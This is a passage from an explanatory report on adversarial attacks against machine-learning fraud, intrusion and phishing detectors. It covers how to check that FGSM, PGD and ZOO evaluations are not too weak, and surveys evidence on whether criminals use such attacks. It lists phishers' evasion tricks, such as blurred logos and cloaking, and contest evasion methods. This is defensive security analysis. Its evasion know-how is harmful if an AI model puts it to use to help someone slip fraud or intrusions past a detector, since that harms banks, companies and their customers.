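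PGD also did less damage than FGSM to both defended networks, although it should do more, probably because of its settings. It took ten steps of 0.01, so it could move each column by at most 0.1 from its random starting point, while the budget was 0.3. If the best direction for a column never changed, PGD would end up an average of only 0.09 from the original value in that direction, compared with 0.3 for FGSM. The defended networks trained against PGD with the same small steps, so they may be weak against a version that uses the whole budget.

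The layer penalties may not have worked as intended. Each one multiplies the shift in a layer by an adjustable weight, and training lowered both weights from 1 to about −19. A negative weight rewards larger shifts instead of penalizing them. The shifts still shrank during training, so other parts of the method may have caused the decrease.

### Checks that expose a weak test

Carlini and colleagues list checks that would have caught many of these problems. They warn that a useless defence could pass every check, so a tester still has to think about how someone would attack the specific defence being tested.

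If changes can be any size, an attack should succeed on every record, because the attacker could replace a hostile record with a copy of a normal one. If success levels off below 100%, the attack is missing changes that would work. On the rounding detector, FGSM's success rate stays at 0% however large ε becomes. The FGSM test on card payments also fails this check, because recall stayed at 0.56 as ε grew. Testers should therefore plot success against a range of size limits instead of reporting one value.

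The attack's success rate should also never fall as the budget grows, since a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. If the rate falls, the attack may be overshooting, as FGSM did on the detector that flagged both very short and very long flows.

An iterative attack such as PGD should do at least as well as a single-step attack such as FGSM. If it does worse, its steps may be too small, or it may be stuck at a point where no small step raises the loss. Plotting the loss after each step can show which. If the loss is still rising at the end, the attack needs more or larger steps. If the loss jumps up and down, smaller steps may help.

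Another simple check is to double the number of attack steps. If the success rate rises, the original attack stopped too early. Carlini and colleagues point out that few real attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. Query-based attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, so ten steps of ZOO are unlikely to be enough.

White-box attacks should succeed more often than query-only attacks. If they succeed less often, that is a sign of gradient masking, as with the k-Winners-Take-All defense. The tester should examine the records on which only the query-only attack succeeded and find out why the white-box attack failed on them.

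Testing a detector with random changes doesn't depend on gradients or careful settings. On the rounding detector, random changes of up to 0.1 per feature get the hostile record past it about one time in 21, while FGSM never succeeds. Carlini and colleagues suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per record, which would almost certainly reveal this weakness.

Finally, testers should count a hostile record as evading the detector if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If FGSM succeeds on 50 of 100 records and ZOO on a different 30, an attacker who can use both gets 80 past the detector. Reporting only FGSM's 50% would leave out the 30 records on which only ZOO succeeds.

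## Do real intruders and fraudsters attack this way?

No intruder or fraudster is publicly known to have used FGSM, C&W or ZOO against a detector. Criminals do evade machine-learning detectors, but mostly with simple tricks and guesses. The best evidence concerns phishing, in which criminals use fake login pages to steal passwords. Much less is publicly known about the intrusions and card frauds that detectors miss.

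### What phishers did to a commercial detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched a security company's logs for adversarial examples. The company's phishing detector uses several image classifiers to compare a page's logo, layout and login form with those of well-known brands. It blocks or allows a page automatically when its confidence is high, and sends the rest to human analysts.

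In July 2022 the detector flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them and stopped once they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The rest were unlike the training data, for example because a company had changed its logo. The table shows what the phishers had done to the 100 pages.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
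| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Added extra forms or images | 10 |
| Added a background pattern | 8 |
| Disguised the words "log in" | 6 |
| Masked part of the page | 3 |

The counts add up to 147 because some pages combined several tricks. Anyone with an image editor could make most of these changes, and phishers have used similar ones for decades to stop software from reading text in images.

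Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that these pages are unlikely to have come from gradient calculations, but they can't rule it out. When they presented the work in 2023, their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". Even if they could perfectly recognise pages made with gradients, finding none in 100 would still be consistent with a true share of up to about 3%.

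The sample may also have missed the most successful evasions, because it included only pages the detector classified with low confidence. C&W with κ = 0 stops at the decision boundary, so a page made that way would probably have reached the analysts. A large κ might have produced a page that the detector allowed with high confidence, and no analyst would have seen it.

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as a detector. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people real pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, but most participants easily recognised others. Intruders and fraudsters seldom have to fool a person too, so they may have more freedom than phishers to make large changes.

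### The model is only one obstacle

Tests usually attack one model, but a real attacker faces a whole system. One of Apruzzese's co-authors worked at Meta, and Apruzzese and colleagues describe four layers that Facebook used against spam:

1. The first checks whether a program is performing the action.
2. The second checks whether the account obtained its access legitimately.
3. The third compares the account's behaviour with that of normal users.
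4. The fourth examines the content itself, often with the kind of deep-learning model that research papers attack.

ZOO would have trouble with the first layer, which looks for rapid, repeated queries. Its slope estimates would also be unreliable because a blocked spammer can't tell which layer responded, and the same post may get different responses at different times.

In a public discussion in July 2022, Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued that the main cost for an attacker is building a tool that produces many varied attacks with no common trace, not finding an adversarial example. He bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if criminals used them on a large scale.

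Earlier in the discussion, the researcher Battista Biggio argued that automated searches may still help find blind spots in complex systems. Apruzzese and colleagues think Biggio and Berlin had different attackers in mind. Berlin meant criminals who reuse a method on thousands of targets, while many research papers assume a more subtle attacker. A fraud ring testing stolen cards in bulk fits Berlin's description better than an intruder trying to break into one particular company.

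### A contest with the access that ZOO needs

A 2021 contest shows how skilled people attack a detector when they can see its scores. Contestants had to get ten phishing pages past seven detectors by altering the pages without changing how they looked. They could query the detectors with any page and see the phishing probability each one returned. A page passed a detector if that probability was below 0.1, and ties went to the team that had made the fewest queries.

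Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors:

| Place | Queries | First submission | Last submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | Day 31 | Day 42 |
| Second | 343 | Day 31 | Day 41 |
| Third | 608 | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Fourth | 9,982 | Day 17 | Day 42 |

Testing all ten pages once on all seven detectors takes 70 queries, so the winners used fewer than five full rounds. They relied on detailed knowledge of HTML, the code behind web pages. For comparison, with 320 queries ZOO could estimate only two full gradients for one flow record with 80 features.

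The winners said they first considered copying the detectors with a surrogate model but rejected the idea because it would have taken too many queries. Their choice of method therefore depended partly on the contest's rules. The fourth team probably automated its search, which may have taken less human time even though it used about 31 times as many queries as the winners did.

Apruzzese and colleagues use the contest to argue that query counts are a poor measure of the effort an attack takes. The third-placed contestant worked alone and finished in 12 days, while the two winners took up to 42 days. The winners spent some of that time waiting to see how others did, so the days don't measure working hours, but they show that an attack using few queries can still take a lot of human effort.

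### What practitioners fear and have seen

Surveys give a broader view, though they include many people who don't work on fraud or intrusion. Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, interviewed 28 organisations, including ten in cybersecurity and two banks. When asked which attack on machine learning would affect them most, ten chose data poisoning, six chose model theft and only two chose adversarial examples. (The published counts add up to 29, although each organisation could choose only one attack.)

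The low ranking may partly reflect unfamiliarity, because only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their models. One security analyst called such attacks futuristic and worried more about targeted phishing and ordinary malware.

In *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, but only five described an attack on machine learning, and three of those described evasion. One involved job applicants who spammed a recruitment system to improve their chances. The other two involved image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose. None of the three involved fraud or network intrusion.

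Another answer in the same survey describes something closer to a query attack. Users tried different comments to see which ones triggered a company's spam and abuse models, then shared what they learned. They were searching by hand, with access only to the models' decisions. Grosse and colleagues also found that people at security companies rated evasion significantly more relevant than other respondents did.

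*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) reports a follow-up survey of 271 practitioners about what outsiders could do with their systems. Only 4.1% gave outsiders access to both the model and its inputs, which a direct FGSM or C&W attack needs. Another 34.6% gave outsiders the access needed for a query attack but kept the model private.

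The number of queries also matters. ZOO needs 160 queries to estimate one full gradient for a record with 80 features, and the last column below shows how many full gradients it could estimate.

| Queries allowed | Practitioners | Full ZOO gradients |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | 0 |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 0 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 0 to 6 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 6 to 625 |
| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 625 or more |
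| Unlimited | 15.6% | Unlimited |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

About a quarter of the practitioners (24.1%) therefore allowed at least 1,000 queries, enough for ZOO to begin a search. The survey didn't cover whether their systems returned scores or only labels, so some may be open to HopSkipJump but not to ZOO. Grosse and colleagues point out that real exposure could also be higher, because practitioners can report only the routes into their systems that they know about.

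A newer interview study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), examines whether practitioners' backgrounds affect their concern about these attacks and whether time and money affect how companies respond. Its hypotheses don't address how often attacks happen.

### Incidents, demonstrations and vendor claims

The broadest search for public cases dates from August 2022, when Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. They got two results for the keyword "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", and found no evidence that adversarial examples or gradient calculations had caused a real incident.

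Later papers mostly repeat this finding. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite it, so they don't independently confirm it. The claim that there is no known case therefore rests mainly on one database search, one company's phishing logs and the lack of a counterexample since. This evidence doesn't include the private incident records of banks and network operators.

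In confirmed cases, criminals have got past deployed defences by other means. Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, in *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, studied phishing messages that recipients at five companies reported over ten months. The messages had passed every security layer.

To examine the messages, the researchers had to build a tool that could get around cloaking. A cloaked website shows a harmless page to automated scanners and a fake login page to people. Cloaking defeats a detector without exploiting any weakness in its model, because the model never receives the fake login page. Testing the model with FGSM, C&W or ZOO therefore can't reveal the problem.

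A laboratory attack on part of Gmail's malware detection system comes closer to these tests. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) attacked a model that identifies file types, using gradients to find the most useful places to change a file. They studied how fooling this one model could weaken or bypass the whole system, so several layers of defense don't always make a weak model harmless.

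Researchers did that in a study, which is not evidence that criminals have done the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* also suggests that a real attacker might try random changes and keep whichever worked best, without using gradients. Such an attack would be closer to the random searches that testers use on tree ensembles than to FGSM.

Claims that criminals now automate these attacks with AI have weaker support. In *Adversarial AI*, a blog post from the fraud-prevention company Darwinium, which has a commercial interest in the claim, Moody (2025) says that fraudsters use language models and coding assistants to build adaptive attacks at scale. Investigators would need evidence such as the attacker's code or a query log to confirm that a fraudster or an AI agent had run a search like ZOO.

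### Does a lack of cases mean a lack of attacks?

The simplest explanation for the lack of cases is that criminals don't need these attacks. If blurring a logo works, a phisher has no reason to train a surrogate model and compute gradients. *A No-Defense Defense* argues that the most practical attacks on intrusion detectors are blind changes, which require no queries and no knowledge of the model. It also argues that most defences against gradient attacks require too many resources for the little protection they give in practice.

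This is a good argument about how a security team should spend its money, but it is less convincing as evidence that nobody uses automated searches, because a successful search may leave no recognisable trace. If a fraudster charges 218 euros to get past the two-question tree, which flags payments above 218.67, the bank's records would look the same whether the fraudster guessed the amount or found it with a program.

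When a bank misses a fraud, it often finds out because the customer disputes the payment, but it can't tell from the dispute how the fraudster chose the amount. A network operator may never learn about a missed intrusion. So the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that careful attackers with a single target don't attack this way. It is stronger evidence against large-scale attacks, since someone would be more likely to notice thousands of similar records.

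Coding assistants could also plausibly reduce the work of engineering a varied attack tool, which Berlin regarded as the most demanding part. They would not remove the other obstacles, such as query limits, checks for automation and the loss of a stolen card after a declined payment. If automated evasion does become common, it will probably rely on labels and random changes, because few outsiders can get the model. Even with a surrogate model, researchers got only 13.6% of their altered frauds accepted by a production fraud system.

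The tests can still be useful even if no criminal ever uses these attacks, because they search for a model's worst failures. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) distinguishes this laboratory use from assessing real-world risk. It calls for more realistic threat models for risk assessment, and also identifies situations where an organisation does need a robust model.

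A bank or network operator would naturally start by testing its detector on evasions from its own past incidents. Many will change the input by more than a typical ε allows, for example through a much smaller payment, a new card or a scan spread over several days. A detector could do well against FGSM and still miss all three. Once these simple methods stop working, criminals will have more reason to pay for an automated search, and query-based tests will become more relevant to the bank's losses.
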